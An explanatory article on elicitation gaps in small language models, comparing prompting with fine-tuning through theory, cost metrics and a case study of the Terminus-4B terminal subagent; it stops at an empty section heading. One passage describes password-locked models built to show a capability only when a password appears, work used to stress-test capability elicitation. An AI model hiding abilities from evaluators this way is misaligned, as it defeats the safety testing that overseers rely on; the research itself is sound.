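# Elicitation Gaps in Small Language Models: When Prompting Fails and Fine-Tuning Succeeds

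## What prompting, fine-tuning and an elicitation gap are

A language model is a program that continues text. Its abilities depend on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. Small models have roughly 1 to 10 billion of them. Developers adapt a model to a task in two main ways. They can prompt it, which changes only the text it receives, such as instructions, worked examples or retrieved documents, or they can fine-tune it, which changes its weights through further training on the task.

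Fine-tuning often works better than prompting. In *Terminus-4B*, Garg, Nitin and Huang (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter model as a helper that runs terminal commands for a larger coding model and reports the results. With instructions alone, it did the job poorly, and the larger model often redid its work. After fine-tuning, it roughly matched the leading commercial models in the same role. The model may already have had the ability but not used it when prompted, or fine-tuning may have created it. Its poor performance with instructions alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because we would expect it in either case.

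### What a prompt changes and what training changes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, $x_{<t}$, it computes a probability $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ for each possible next token $x_t$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The program running the model picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Prompting changes the preceding tokens $x_{<t}$, while fine-tuning changes the weights $\theta$.

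Given the prompt "Translate into English: chat", a model might reply with a paragraph about cats and conversations. If the user puts three solved pairs in front of it (*chien*, dog; *maison*, house; *pain*, bread), a one-word answer becomes far more probable. The model's weights don't change, and the old behaviour returns if the user deletes the examples.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from demonstrations, texts that show the job done well. Training adjusts the weights to make each demonstrated token more probable, by reducing the loss

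$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in A} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $A$ is the set of positions that the model itself should write. If the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds about 0.1. When a stronger model wrote the demonstrations, the procedure is called distillation.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a way to score attempts but no demonstrations. The model tries a task several times, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. If a weak model fails every attempt in the same way, the rewards are all equal and its weights get no useful update. This is one reason developers often run SFT first.

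Both kinds of training can adjust every weight, but many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction, so that the model computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that share an inner dimension $r$, the rank. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers and a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,000. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), a rank-1 adapter recovered 73–90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on reasoning, with about 0.03% as many trainable parameters. The small size of the correction suggests, but only weakly, that the training drew on something already in the weights, because even a few thousand numbers can store new information.

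### Agents and trajectories

The terminal helper is an agent: a model that acts through tools, in a loop. A surrounding program, the scaffold, passes the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes some reasoning and requests a tool call, the scaffold carries out the call and appends the output to the text, and the model reads the longer text and continues. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or hits a limit on steps. The full record of one such run is a trajectory, which Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, write as

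$$\tau = (p, t_1, r_1, o_1, \ldots, t_N, r_N, o_N, t_{N+1}, y),$$

with $p$ for the prompt, $t_i$ for reasoning, $r_i$ for a tool request, $o_i$ for the tool's output and $y$ for the final answer.

Here is an invented trajectory of five steps. The task is to run a project's tests and report what fails. The prompt is 500 tokens long, and the model writes 100 tokens each time it runs.

| Step | Command requested | Output | Tokens read before the request | Tokens in the output |
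|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the project's files | File names | 500 | 200 |
| 2 | Build the project | Failure: a library is missing | 800 | 1,500 |
| 3 | Install the library | Success | 2,400 | 300 |
| 4 | Build again and run all tests | 38 of 40 tests pass | 2,800 | 2,000 |
| 5 | Rerun the two failing tests in detail | Both fail on the same date format | 4,900 | 400 |

The model then reads 5,400 tokens to write its report. The finished record is 5,500 tokens long, but the model has read 16,800 in total because it rereads the whole text before every request. The log of the failed build accounts for 6,000 of these, since the model read its 1,500 tokens four times. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the overhead of a tool call as compounding for this reason. A wasted call early in a run adds more tokens to the total than the same call at the end.

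### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is any method of getting a model to perform as well as it can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, uses the word for experiments that unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training. The techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds and groups of models that criticise one another. None of these changes the model's weights. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses the term more broadly. Its *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists prompting and fine-tuning on the specific task as the two common methods.

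An elicitation gap is a difference between two scores of one model on one task. If $S(e)$ is the score under method $e$, $e_0$ is the method that a given test used and $E$ is the set of methods that anyone has tried, then

$$\text{gap} = \max_{e \in E} S(e) - S(e_0).$$

The size of the gap depends on $E$. Suppose a model solves 35% of a set of tasks under plain instructions, 50% under the best prompt found so far and 70% after fine-tuning. Its gap is 15 points if only prompts count and 35 if fine-tuning counts too. If someone then finds a prompt that reaches 65%, the gap among prompts doubles to 30 points and the lead of fine-tuning over prompting shrinks from 20 points to 5, even though the model has not changed. A reported lead for fine-tuning is therefore more convincing the more thoroughly prompts were searched.

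Trying more methods can raise the best known score but never lower it, so a measured score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Redwood Research defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on performance in deployment. To claim such a bound, an evaluator needs both the score and an argument that no better method is available. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) similarly argue in *Frontier Lag* that a statement about a model's capabilities that omits the elicitation method describes only a testing configuration. Published work often leaves out the configuration. In their audit of academic papers, only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on.

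Including fine-tuning in $E$ raises a problem that prompts mostly avoid. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which arguably makes a different model. The higher score can be credited to the original model only if training revealed an ability instead of teaching it. *Bits That Count* tries to measure this distinction.

### Why a prompt fails

Some failures are due to chance, because a model picks each token partly at random. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, ran Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, 32 times on each of 100 terminal tasks. On average, 42.0% of attempts succeeded, but the model solved 85.0% of the tasks at least once. It could therefore solve most of the tasks, but not reliably. Other failures persist however many times the model tries. On one token authentication task from a harder set, the same model failed all 32 times, while GLM-5.2, a much stronger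 model, succeeded 26 times.

When a model keeps failing like this, there are three possible explanations:

- The ability is absent. Nothing in the weights supports the task, and no wording would help.
- The ability is present and a better prompt would show it, perhaps one that spells out the output format or includes an example.
- The ability is present but no practical prompt shows it. The text that would work might be too long for the model to use, or nobody may be able to find it.

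Testing whether a prompt can elicit a capability is trivial if the prompt is allowed to supply that capability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across representative inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. In their example of translating single French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. The rule is harder to apply to agents. A prompt for the terminal helper could list common build errors with their remedies, but it is unclear how long that list can get before it supplies the ability, as the dictionary does.

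Greenblatt and colleagues say a capability is hidden from a developer or auditor who does not know the prompt that brings it out. They deliberately built models that show a capability only when the prompt contains a password. Whether a prompt is practical therefore depends partly on who is searching for it. Their definition of having a capability excludes anything that only fine-tuning can bring out. "Latent ability" is broader and covers whatever the weights already support but ordinary use does not show, including abilities that no reasonable prompt brings out.

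One reasonable prompt that works reliably proves that a model has an ability. Failed prompts, however many, don't prove that the ability is absent, because another prompt might work, though a long and skilled search makes absence more plausible. Success after fine-tuning shows that the model can learn the task, but not whether the ability was already there or the training created it.

Different parts of a job can also fail for different reasons. A terminal helper has to choose commands, read long logs and decide what the larger model needs to know. It might choose commands well under any sensible prompt but still write useless reports for the larger model until someone trains it.

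### What a run costs

The usual score for an agent is its success rate, the share of tasks it completes. Trajectory-level efficiency compares the resources a whole run uses with the success it achieves, and researchers measure those resources in several ways. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) reports model calls, tokens, money and steps per task alongside the success rate. *MyAG* (2026) adds up the tokens read and written at every step into a single total, with a different weight for each type, and counts the resources used by actions in the outside environment separately.

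Raw step counts penalise hard tasks, which need more steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the length of the shortest successful trajectory by the length of the actual one. If the agent in the example could have skipped listing files, it scores 4/5, or 0.8. A failed run scores zero. The measure doesn't work for open-ended tasks, because nobody knows their shortest successful trajectory.

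Iskandar and Gamez avoid that requirement by dividing the number of useful tool calls by the number of all calls. A call is useful if it makes the agent more likely to solve the task, and a second language model judges whether it did. They checked the judge by taking tools away from GPT-5.3-Codex, a large coding model, on 25 debugging tasks. The model solved 8 tasks with all its tools, 9 without two tools whose calls the judge had mostly rated useless, and 6 when a log-reading tool was also removed. Both changes are in the expected direction, but they amount to only a few tasks.

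Repeated work should be counted separately. Ye and colleagues define a repeated call as one that closely matches an earlier call in its tool, inputs and result. They distinguish repeated calls from new calls that bring no useful information, which are more common. They examined 221 trajectories by Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters on GAIA, a benchmark of long tool-use tasks, and judged that 68.0% of all calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. Work can also be repeated across agents, for example when a main agent reruns a helper's commands because the helper's report was too vague to use.

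Cheapness alone is no virtue. An agent that answers at once, without opening a file, has the lowest cost of all. Cost per successful run guards against this. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it as

$$v = \frac{C}{R},$$

where $C$ is the expected cost of one attempt and $R$ is the probability that the attempt succeeds. The reasoning is that independent attempts need $1/R$ tries on average to reach the first success. If $R$ is zero, the cost is infinite. In practice someone must also notice which attempt succeeded, and small models do this badly. When Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B choose the best of its own 32 attempts, its choice was correct on 54.2% of the tasks, against the 85.0% that a perfect judge would have reached. Without an outside check such as a test suite, the true cost per usable result is higher than the formula gives.

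Two hypothetical agents illustrate what a success rate can leave out. Both run the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same 100 tasks, one with careful instructions and the other after fine-tuning.

| | Prompted agent | Fine-tuned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 60 | 60 |
| Tool calls per run | 14 | 6 |
| Repeated calls per run | 5 | 1 |
| Tokens per run | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| Cost per run | 6 cents | 2 cents |
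| Cost per successful run | 10 cents | 3.3 cents |

The elicitation gap is zero when measured by success rate, but the prompted agent costs three times as much per successful run. Real runs differ at least as much: on one GAIA task, three versions of the 27-billion-parameter model in Ye and colleagues' study all answered correctly, using 15, 3 and 7 tool calls. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, found no correlation between the resources that frontier models used and their results.

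A limit on tool calls can also turn a difference in the number of calls into a difference in success rate. Suppose a prompted agent and a fine-tuned agent each succeed in 60 of 100 runs, but 25 of the prompted agent's successes take more than 10 tool calls, while the fine-tuned agent never needs more than 10. If the tester allows at most 10 calls per run, the prompted agent's success rate drops to 35% and the fine-tuned agent's stays at 60%. The limit creates a gap of 25 percentage points, although neither agent has changed.

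## What theory says a prompt can and cannot do

A language model with fixed weights is a single function from text to next-token probabilities. Different prompts can bring out different behaviours, but only those the weights allow. Fine-tuning changes the function by updating the weights.

Short prompts can produce only a tiny share of all conceivable behaviours. For example, with a vocabulary of 10 tokens, there are $10^{10}$ ways to map every one-token input to a one-token reply. There are only 10 possible one-token prompts, so they can select at most 10 of those mappings. This doesn't rule out much in practice, because most of the $10^{10}$ mappings are useless and the useful ones may be among the 10. Whether they are depends on what the model learned in training.

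### Selecting a task the model has met

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat prompting as a way of giving the model evidence about which task it faces. Suppose training has exposed a model to many tasks $\tau$. An ideal predictor would then compute

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\tau p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \tau)\; p(\tau \mid x_{<t}).$$

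The first factor is the prediction for a given task, which is fixed by training. The second is the probability that this is the current task, which a prompt can change. For example, three solved word pairs make "give a one-word translation" much more probable than "chat about cats". If the target is one of the training tasks, a long enough prompt can push its probability close to 1, and the model then predicts as well as a specialist. This guarantee doesn't cover tasks that need behaviour unlike anything in training.

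Prompting can fail even when training has covered the relevant material. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks to predict the flips of coins with random biases. A prompt could adapt the networks to a single coin with a bias of 0.2, but no prompt could fully adapt them to an equal mixture of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, even though training had covered both. The flips in a prompt push the network's estimate towards one bias, and the estimate cannot concentrate on two biases at once. Fine-tuning the weights can remove this limit. The theory is harder to apply to a real language model, because nobody has a list of the tasks in its training data.

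### Why a prompt cannot redirect attention

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) found that the mechanics of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, limit what a prefix can do. A prefix consists of freely chosen vectors that the developer inserts before the input at every layer. Every text prompt corresponds to some prefix, but not the other way round, so if no prefix can do something, no prompt can either.

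A transformer layer represents each token as a vector $x_i$ and uses attention to move information between positions. Position $i$ gives position $j$ the weight

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r=1}^{p} e^{s_{ir}}}, \qquad s_{ij} \propto x_i^\top H x_j,$$

where $p$ is the number of tokens and the matrix $H$ comes from the model's weights. The output at position $i$ is the weighted sum $t_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$, where $W_V$ is another weight matrix. Now put one prefix vector $x_0$ in front. It adds a term to the denominator but leaves every $s_{ij}$ between content tokens as it was:

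$$A'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i0}} + \sum_{r=1}^{p} e^{s_{ir}}} = A_{ij}\,(1 - A'_{i0}).$$

The prefix takes a share $A'_{i0}$ of the attention, and all the content tokens shrink by the same factor. If three tokens had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the prefix takes half, they end up with 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first still gets twice as much as the second. The layer's output becomes

$$t'_i = A'_{i0}\, W_V x_0 + (1 - A'_{i0})\, t_i,$$

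which is the old output, scaled down, plus a push in a direction that doesn't depend on the content. Fine-tuning can change $H$, and so it can reverse which token gets the most attention.

Petrov and colleagues tested this on small networks. A single-layer network had learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a trained prefix scored 0% because the network kept attending to the smallest digits first. Another network had learned four tasks in equal shares and picked among them at random. A prefix raised its accuracy on the chosen task from about 25% to at least 90%. With a prefix, a deeper network could combine two of its tasks, sorting digits and adding one to each with 93% accuracy, but it reached only 1% on a task that required a new skill, counting how often each digit occurs.

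In a four-layer network, a rank-1 LoRA adapter scored 92% on the counting task, while a 12-vector prefix with the same number of trainable values scored 0%. Even an adapter this small can therefore teach a new skill.

For a text prompt, the attention formula holds exactly only in the first layer. The prompt's effect on each layer changes the inputs to the next, which can move attention towards some content tokens and away from others. In a simplified two-layer case, Petrov and colleagues showed that each extra term depends on a single content token, whereas fine-tuning can change how the network matches pairs of tokens. In experiments in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), prefixes changed language models' attention patterns significantly, and longer prefixes changed them more, but the models still performed badly.

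Petrov and colleagues suggest using prefix-tuning as a test, since a model that still fails a task after it probably lacks a skill the task needs. Such a failure is better evidence of a missing skill than a failed text prompt, because an algorithm can adjust the numbers in a prefix gradually instead of guessing at words. But a prefix can also fail because it is hard to train. The same vector has to attract attention and push the output the right way, and these requirements can conflict. The clean results also come from toy networks, and it is not yet known how well they apply to large pretrained models.

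### Why universality doesn't settle the matter

Other theorems show that prompts can be very powerful. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that prompting is Turing-complete. There is a single transformer of fixed size that can compute any computable function $\varphi$ on every input $x$, given a prompt that depends only on $\varphi$.

They built this transformer by hand as an interpreter for a simple programming language. A program can move along two tapes of zeros and ones, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the current digit, or halt. The prompt is the program, written in an alphabet of 23 tokens. The transformer writes down each instruction as it executes it, then reads the record back to work out what the tapes contain. It needs this record because a transformer that answers immediately cannot even compute whether a string contains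 an odd number of ones. This is consistent with the limit on attention, because the interpreter's weights already contain every attention pattern it needs and the prompt only has to supply the program.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, also showed universality without designed weights. Given a suitable soft prompt (a prompt made of freely chosen vectors instead of words), a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of fairly smooth functions. In effect, the soft prompt stores sample inputs with the function's values at those inputs, and attention returns an average of the values, weighted towards the inputs nearest the query. The random network has learned nothing, so the ability must come from the prompt. Under the rule of Greenblatt and colleagues, such a prompt is unreasonable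 for the same reason as one containing a French–English dictionary. Universality therefore cannot show that an ability was already in the weights.

Qiu and colleagues' result also doesn't guarantee a usable prompt for a particular trained model. A 4-billion-parameter model gets its weights from ordinary training, which doesn't aim to produce their interpreter. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied text prompts for arbitrary transformers and found limits related to length. If the prompt is much shorter than the answer, and the answer is long enough, the prompt barely changes the average log-probability per token. If the prompt is far longer than the answer, the query has little influence, and the model tends to give the same answer to different queries of the same length that end in the same token.

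The result on short prompts is weaker than it sounds, because a small average gain per token can still have a large effect on a whole answer. An average gain of 0.005 in log-probability per token adds up to 5 over 1,000 tokens, which makes the whole answer about 150 times more probable. In an agent's run, a prompt that changes only the first command can also change everything that follows. The theorems describe what happens as lengths grow, but they don't establish the length at which the trouble starts for a real model.

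Even when a good prompt exists, finding it can be hard. Yu and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt of polynomial length brings a transformer's loss below a given level. Running the model is enough to check a proposed prompt, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Their proof encodes logic puzzles in specially built transformers, so prompts for ordinary work may be much easier to find, and automatic prompt search often does find good ones. However, a prompt found this way may fit the example tasks and fail on new ones if it is long relative to the number of examples.

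### How errors compound over a run

Qiu and colleagues assume exact arithmetic, so their interpreter runs programs of any length without error, but trained models do make mistakes. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and any mistake ruins the run, a run of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$.

| Steps in the run | Success at 95% per step | Success at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
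| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

The cost moves in the same way. If every failed run goes on to its end and someone then repeats it in full, one success takes $n/p^n$ steps on average. For 30-step runs that is about 140 steps at 95% reliability and 41 at 99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a run can get before its success rate falls to $s$:

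$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At 95% reliability per step, a model can run about 14 steps before its overall success rate falls to one half. Raising reliability to 99% extends this to about 69 steps, roughly five times as many.

These figures depend heavily on what the agent does after a mistake. Suppose it notices each mistake immediately and without extra effort, and the mistake does no lasting damage.

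| After a failed step | Steps per success at 95% | Steps per success at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| The run continues to the end, then starts again | 140 | 41 |
| The run stops at once and starts again | 73 | 35 |
| The agent repeats only the failed step | 32 | 30 |

In the last row, both agents succeed every time if they have no limit on steps, and the difference in cost nearly disappears. A coding agent that reads an error message and corrects its command is close to this case. An agent that deletes the wrong file, or reports a false result that nobody checks, is closer to the first row.

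A model's mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them, turn by turn, to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, accuracy on later turns fell further. Asking the models to check their own answers didn't fully fix this. Qwen3 models showed no such effect when they reasoned before each answer, as reinforcement learning had trained them to do, even if the whole history was wrong. Training may therefore prevent some of an agent's errors and limit the harm from the rest.

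Across tasks of different lengths, the evidence points the other way. Ord (2026), in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up an earlier hypothesis of a constant failure rate after Gus Hamilton analysed data from METR, a group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In the new model the success rate on a task of length $L$ is

$$0.5^{(L/L_{50})^k},$$

where $L_{50}$ is the length at which half the attempts succeed. A constant failure rate would mean $k = 1$, but the estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6. At twice the length $L_{50}$, this gives 35% success instead of 25%. At a tenth of it, the rate is 84% instead of 93%. The two findings are compatible, because METR's data compare many different tasks, with length measured by how long a human needs. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a falling failure rate overall even if the rate stayed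 constant within each task.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls the assumption of independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It adds that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

Even this rough calculation matters for designing experiments. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's reliability from 95% to 99% per step. In a test of 50 single steps, the prompted model would make two or three errors and the fine-tuned one perhaps one or none, a difference that chance could easily produce. In 30-step runs, the prompted model would succeed 21% of the time and the fine-tuned one 74%. If agents can recover from their errors, more of the difference should appear in the number of steps and tokens they use than in their success rates, unless a step limit cuts the slower runs short.

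A large gap in long runs is therefore weak evidence that training taught something new, since slightly better reliability at steps the model could already perform could produce the same gap. One way to test whether it did is to give both models the same half-finished runs and compare only their next step.

Fine-tuning might also shorten the run without making any single step more reliable. If any mistake makes the run fail, an agent with 95% reliability per step succeeds 21% of the time over 30 steps and 46% of the time over 15. With the shorter run, it takes about 32 steps per success, including steps in failed runs, while the 99% agent takes 41 with the 30-step run.

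## Experiments that replace the trained small model with the untrained one

An ablation is the most direct way to investigate whether a particular small model fails at a job because of its prompt or because of its weights. Researchers replace the fine-tuned model in an agent system with the same model before fine-tuning, and keep everything else the same. The "untrained" model has had the general training that lets it follow instructions and call tools, but nobody has trained it for this job.

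If the system performs worse after the swap, the fine-tuning was helping. To test whether a prompt could have provided the same benefit, experimenters need more versions of the system, called arms.

### The arms of a full test

The trained model is the reference, and each of the other arms can rule out a different explanation of its lead.

| Arm | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The system without the small model | The small model makes no difference to the system |
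| Untrained model, same prompt as the trained one | The prompt or the scaffold produces the gain, and training adds nothing |
| Untrained model, with worked examples | The model only needed to see the format or the expected behaviour |
| Untrained model, with an optimized prompt | The prompt was badly written |
| Larger prompted model, same prompt | The prompt lacks information that any model would need |

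If the untrained model matches the trained one once it sees examples, fine-tuning was only one of several ways to bring out the ability. If it stays behind in every arm of the experiment, that strengthens the case that prompting cannot replace training. In an agent system, researchers also have to check what the other components do, because a strong main agent can redo a weak helper's work. The success rate may then hold steady while the cost of running the system rises.

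The apparent gap can depend heavily on what the untrained model's prompt includes. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, had to plan which tools to call. The untrained model scored zero on the main planning measure without tool descriptions in its prompt and 0.47 with them. The fine-tuned model scored 0.635 without descriptions. Most of the difference between zero and 0.635 is therefore due to the missing descriptions. The fine-tuned model leads the untrained model that had descriptions by 0.165, with a prompt about 95% shorter.

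Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that reported better reasoning after RL, comparing their scores for the starting models with scores from official releases and standardized tests. Most of the papers had scored the starting models far too low, and in several cases the model after RL did worse than the properly tested starting model. Ordinary fixes, such as solved examples in the prompt, the recommended sampling settings or a better way of extracting the answer, could account for much of the claimed gain. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers instead of rerunning the models, so differences between test setups may explain some of the discrepancy. Still, they reasonably expect a trained model to at least beat prompting methods that need no training.

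*Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the fuller sets of comparisons. Its agent has to pick the right tools for a request from a collection of 1,419. A model splits the request into steps, a search program finds candidate tools for each step, and the model then chooses one. A request counts as a success only if the final set of tools is exactly right. The untrained Qwen3-8B succeeded on 20.5% of requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone raised this to 36.2%, reinforcement learning (RL) alone to 35.7%, and SFT followed by RL to 41.5%.

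Zhou and colleagues also replaced only the part of the system that splits up the request. The trained 8B model did this best, followed by the untrained 8B model and then Llama-4-Maverick, a prompted model with 402 billion parameters. Size alone evidently doesn't make up for a lack of training in this workflow.

But the workflow itself matters a great deal. Zhou and colleagues ran Llama-4-Maverick, with examples in its prompt, in four different workflows:

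| Workflow for the prompted 402B model | Requests with exactly the right tools |
|---|---|
| Walking down a tree of tool categories | 8.6% |
| The workflow of the trained models | 10.1% |
| Splitting the request, then searching repeatedly for each step | 28.4% |
| One continuous stream of reasoning and searches | 30.6% |

The trained 8B model leads Llama-4-Maverick by 31 points when Maverick uses the paper's own workflow, but by only 11 when Maverick uses the best of the four workflows. The main comparison includes the untrained Qwen3 models only in the paper's own workflow, which suited Maverick badly, so the untrained 8B model's score of 20.5% may understate what it can do.

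### Terminus-4B

The terminal helper built by Garg and colleagues is a subagent. The main agent sends it a request in plain English, such as to run the test suite and report which tests fail. The subagent's only tool is the terminal, where it runs one command per turn, for up to 10 turns by default. It then writes one report covering each command, and the main agent sees only this report. If the subagent reaches the turn limit without writing a report, the scaffold inserts a message instructing it to write one.

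The subagent is meant to keep long build logs and test results out of the main agent's context, where the main agent would reread them at every later step. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with an issue in Serilog, a C# logging library. Without a subagent, the main agent called the terminal 18 times, often repeating a test command with a different filter on the output, and used 2.46 million tokens. With Terminus-4B as the subagent, the main agent used 740,000 tokens. The average savings were much smaller than in this example.

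The subagent's short prompt describes the job, gives a few rules for using the terminal and sets the format of the report. It also contains a worked example in which a build command fails, a corrected one succeeds and a report follows. The untrained model received the same prompt, so it was tested with one example as well as instructions.

Training had two stages. For SFT, Garg and colleagues used recordings of frontier models doing the same job in everyday use of the coding agent. For RL, they used about 2,700 tasks from GitHub projects. The model attempted each task eight times, always starting from the same request and the same state of the code. A frontier model condensed each attempt into a structured summary, and a grader compared this with a summary of a frontier model's attempt on 14 criteria. The reward was

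$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}(q - f) + \tfrac{1}{2}a,$$

where $q$ is the average score for the quality of the work, $f$ the average score for failures such as invented results and missed errors, and $a$ the average score for the detail, accuracy and informativeness of the report. An attempt without a properly marked report received −100 instead, as did one longer than 30,000 tokens. An attempt that ran no commands received −50.

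Garg and colleagues then tested the whole system on about 731 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic programming problems in several languages. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main agent throughout. Frontier-model token counts exclude tokens that the 4-billion-parameter model reads and writes.

| Subagent | Direct terminal calls by the main agent, per task | Frontier-model tokens, compared with no subagent |
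|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | – |
| Vanilla-4B (untrained) | 1.9 | +0.5% |
| SFT-4B (after SFT) | 1.1 | about −13% |
| Terminus-4B (after SFT and RL) | 1.0 | about −13% |

The system solved close to 30% of the tasks in every arm, so the arms differed in the number of frontier-model tokens used. The 13% saving is roughly 110,000 tokens per task.

The untrained subagent took over some of the work, since the main agent's direct terminal calls fell by half. But the main agent saved no tokens. It had to write each request and read each report, and after 27% of the untrained model's reports it went straight to the terminal. Garg and colleagues treat this as a sign of distrust, because the main agent is often redoing work that the report described badly. The rate was 14% with Terminus-4B as the subagent, 6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4% with Claude Opus 4.6. The fine-tuned model's reports were therefore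 still less useful than those of the frontier models, but it saved more frontier-model tokens because its own tokens don't count toward that total.

SFT produced nearly all of the reduction in direct calls and tokens. RL after that barely changed either number, and its main benefit was that the main agent accepted reports more often.

A main agent with its own terminal can work around a poor subagent, so Garg and colleagues ran another experiment in which the main agent had no terminal. They used 150 issues from C# projects, again with Opus as the main agent. The main agent could recover from a bad report only by calling the subagent again. It made 1.51 repeat calls per task with the untrained model, compared with 0.89 with Terminus-4B and about 0.89 with Opus as the subagent. Some repeat calls are normal even with a strong subagent, and the untrained model caused roughly 0.6 more per task.

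In this experiment, the untrained subagent's runs were shorter than the trained models', at about 18,000 tokens, but the main agent used fewer tokens when the subagent was trained. Measuring the subagent alone would make fine-tuning appear to reduce its efficiency. Across the whole system, frontier-model token use was 9.5% higher with the untrained subagent than with Opus as the subagent, and about 20% lower with either trained model.

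Success rates in the C# experiment ranged from 44% to 48%, a difference of at most six of the 150 tasks. With that many tasks, chance alone typically moves a success rate by about 4 points, so training may have had a small effect on success that the experiment could not detect. The differences in direct terminal calls are more convincing because they recurred with three different main agents on the C# tasks. Terminus-4B reduced these calls by 62–79% compared with having no subagent, and the untrained model consistently reduced them the least.

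It is unclear whether the untrained model could have written better reports with a different prompt. It was prompted to write a "compact summary" of each command, while the RL grader scored reports on whether they were detailed, accurate and informative enough for the main agent to continue. The published prompt doesn't mention these criteria. The experiments lack an arm in which the untrained model's prompt includes them, perhaps along with three or four good reports as examples. Opus and Sonnet did well with the original prompt, so it contains enough information for a strong model, but a strong model may be better at working out what a main agent needs to know.

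### Why reinforcement learning stalled without demonstrations

Garg and colleagues also tried RL directly on the untrained model, and the average reward levelled off at about 20. When they started from the SFT model, the reward began at about 37 and rose above 50.

They used a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which judges each attempt against the other attempts at the same task. With eight attempts that earn rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_8$, attempt $i$ gets the score

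$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the eight rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Training favours the choices in attempts with positive scores, so it can only reinforce something that at least one of the eight attempts contains. If all eight reports are vague, none of them shows the model what a good report looks like.

Dividing by $\sigma$ can make this worse. If the eight rewards differ only because the grader is slightly inconsistent, the division scales these differences up to the same size as real ones, and the model learns from noise. Garg and colleagues discarded groups whose rewards were almost identical, but their cutoff was low. Learning from noise would explain why, in the failed run, the model's behaviour moved far from where it started, much further than in the successful run, without any gain in reward.

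Garg and colleagues suggest that the untrained model lacked a basic grasp of the task and its output format. Format cannot be the whole explanation. If the rubric scores run up to 100, as the reported rewards suggest, an average of 20 means that at least 60% of the attempts avoided the −100 penalty and so contained a properly marked report. The untrained model could probably produce a report in the required format, but the report was rarely good.

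RL can work without demonstrations when the model already succeeds often enough. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, for example, RL alone did about as well as SFT alone. If each attempt has a 20.5% chance of success, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 84% of the time. Their training also treated splitting up the request and choosing a tool as separate, single-step problems with their own rewards, which made learning easier.

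A stall therefore indicates that the desired behaviour is rare under the training prompt. The model may still be able to produce it, perhaps more often under another prompt.

### A search agent that stops after one search

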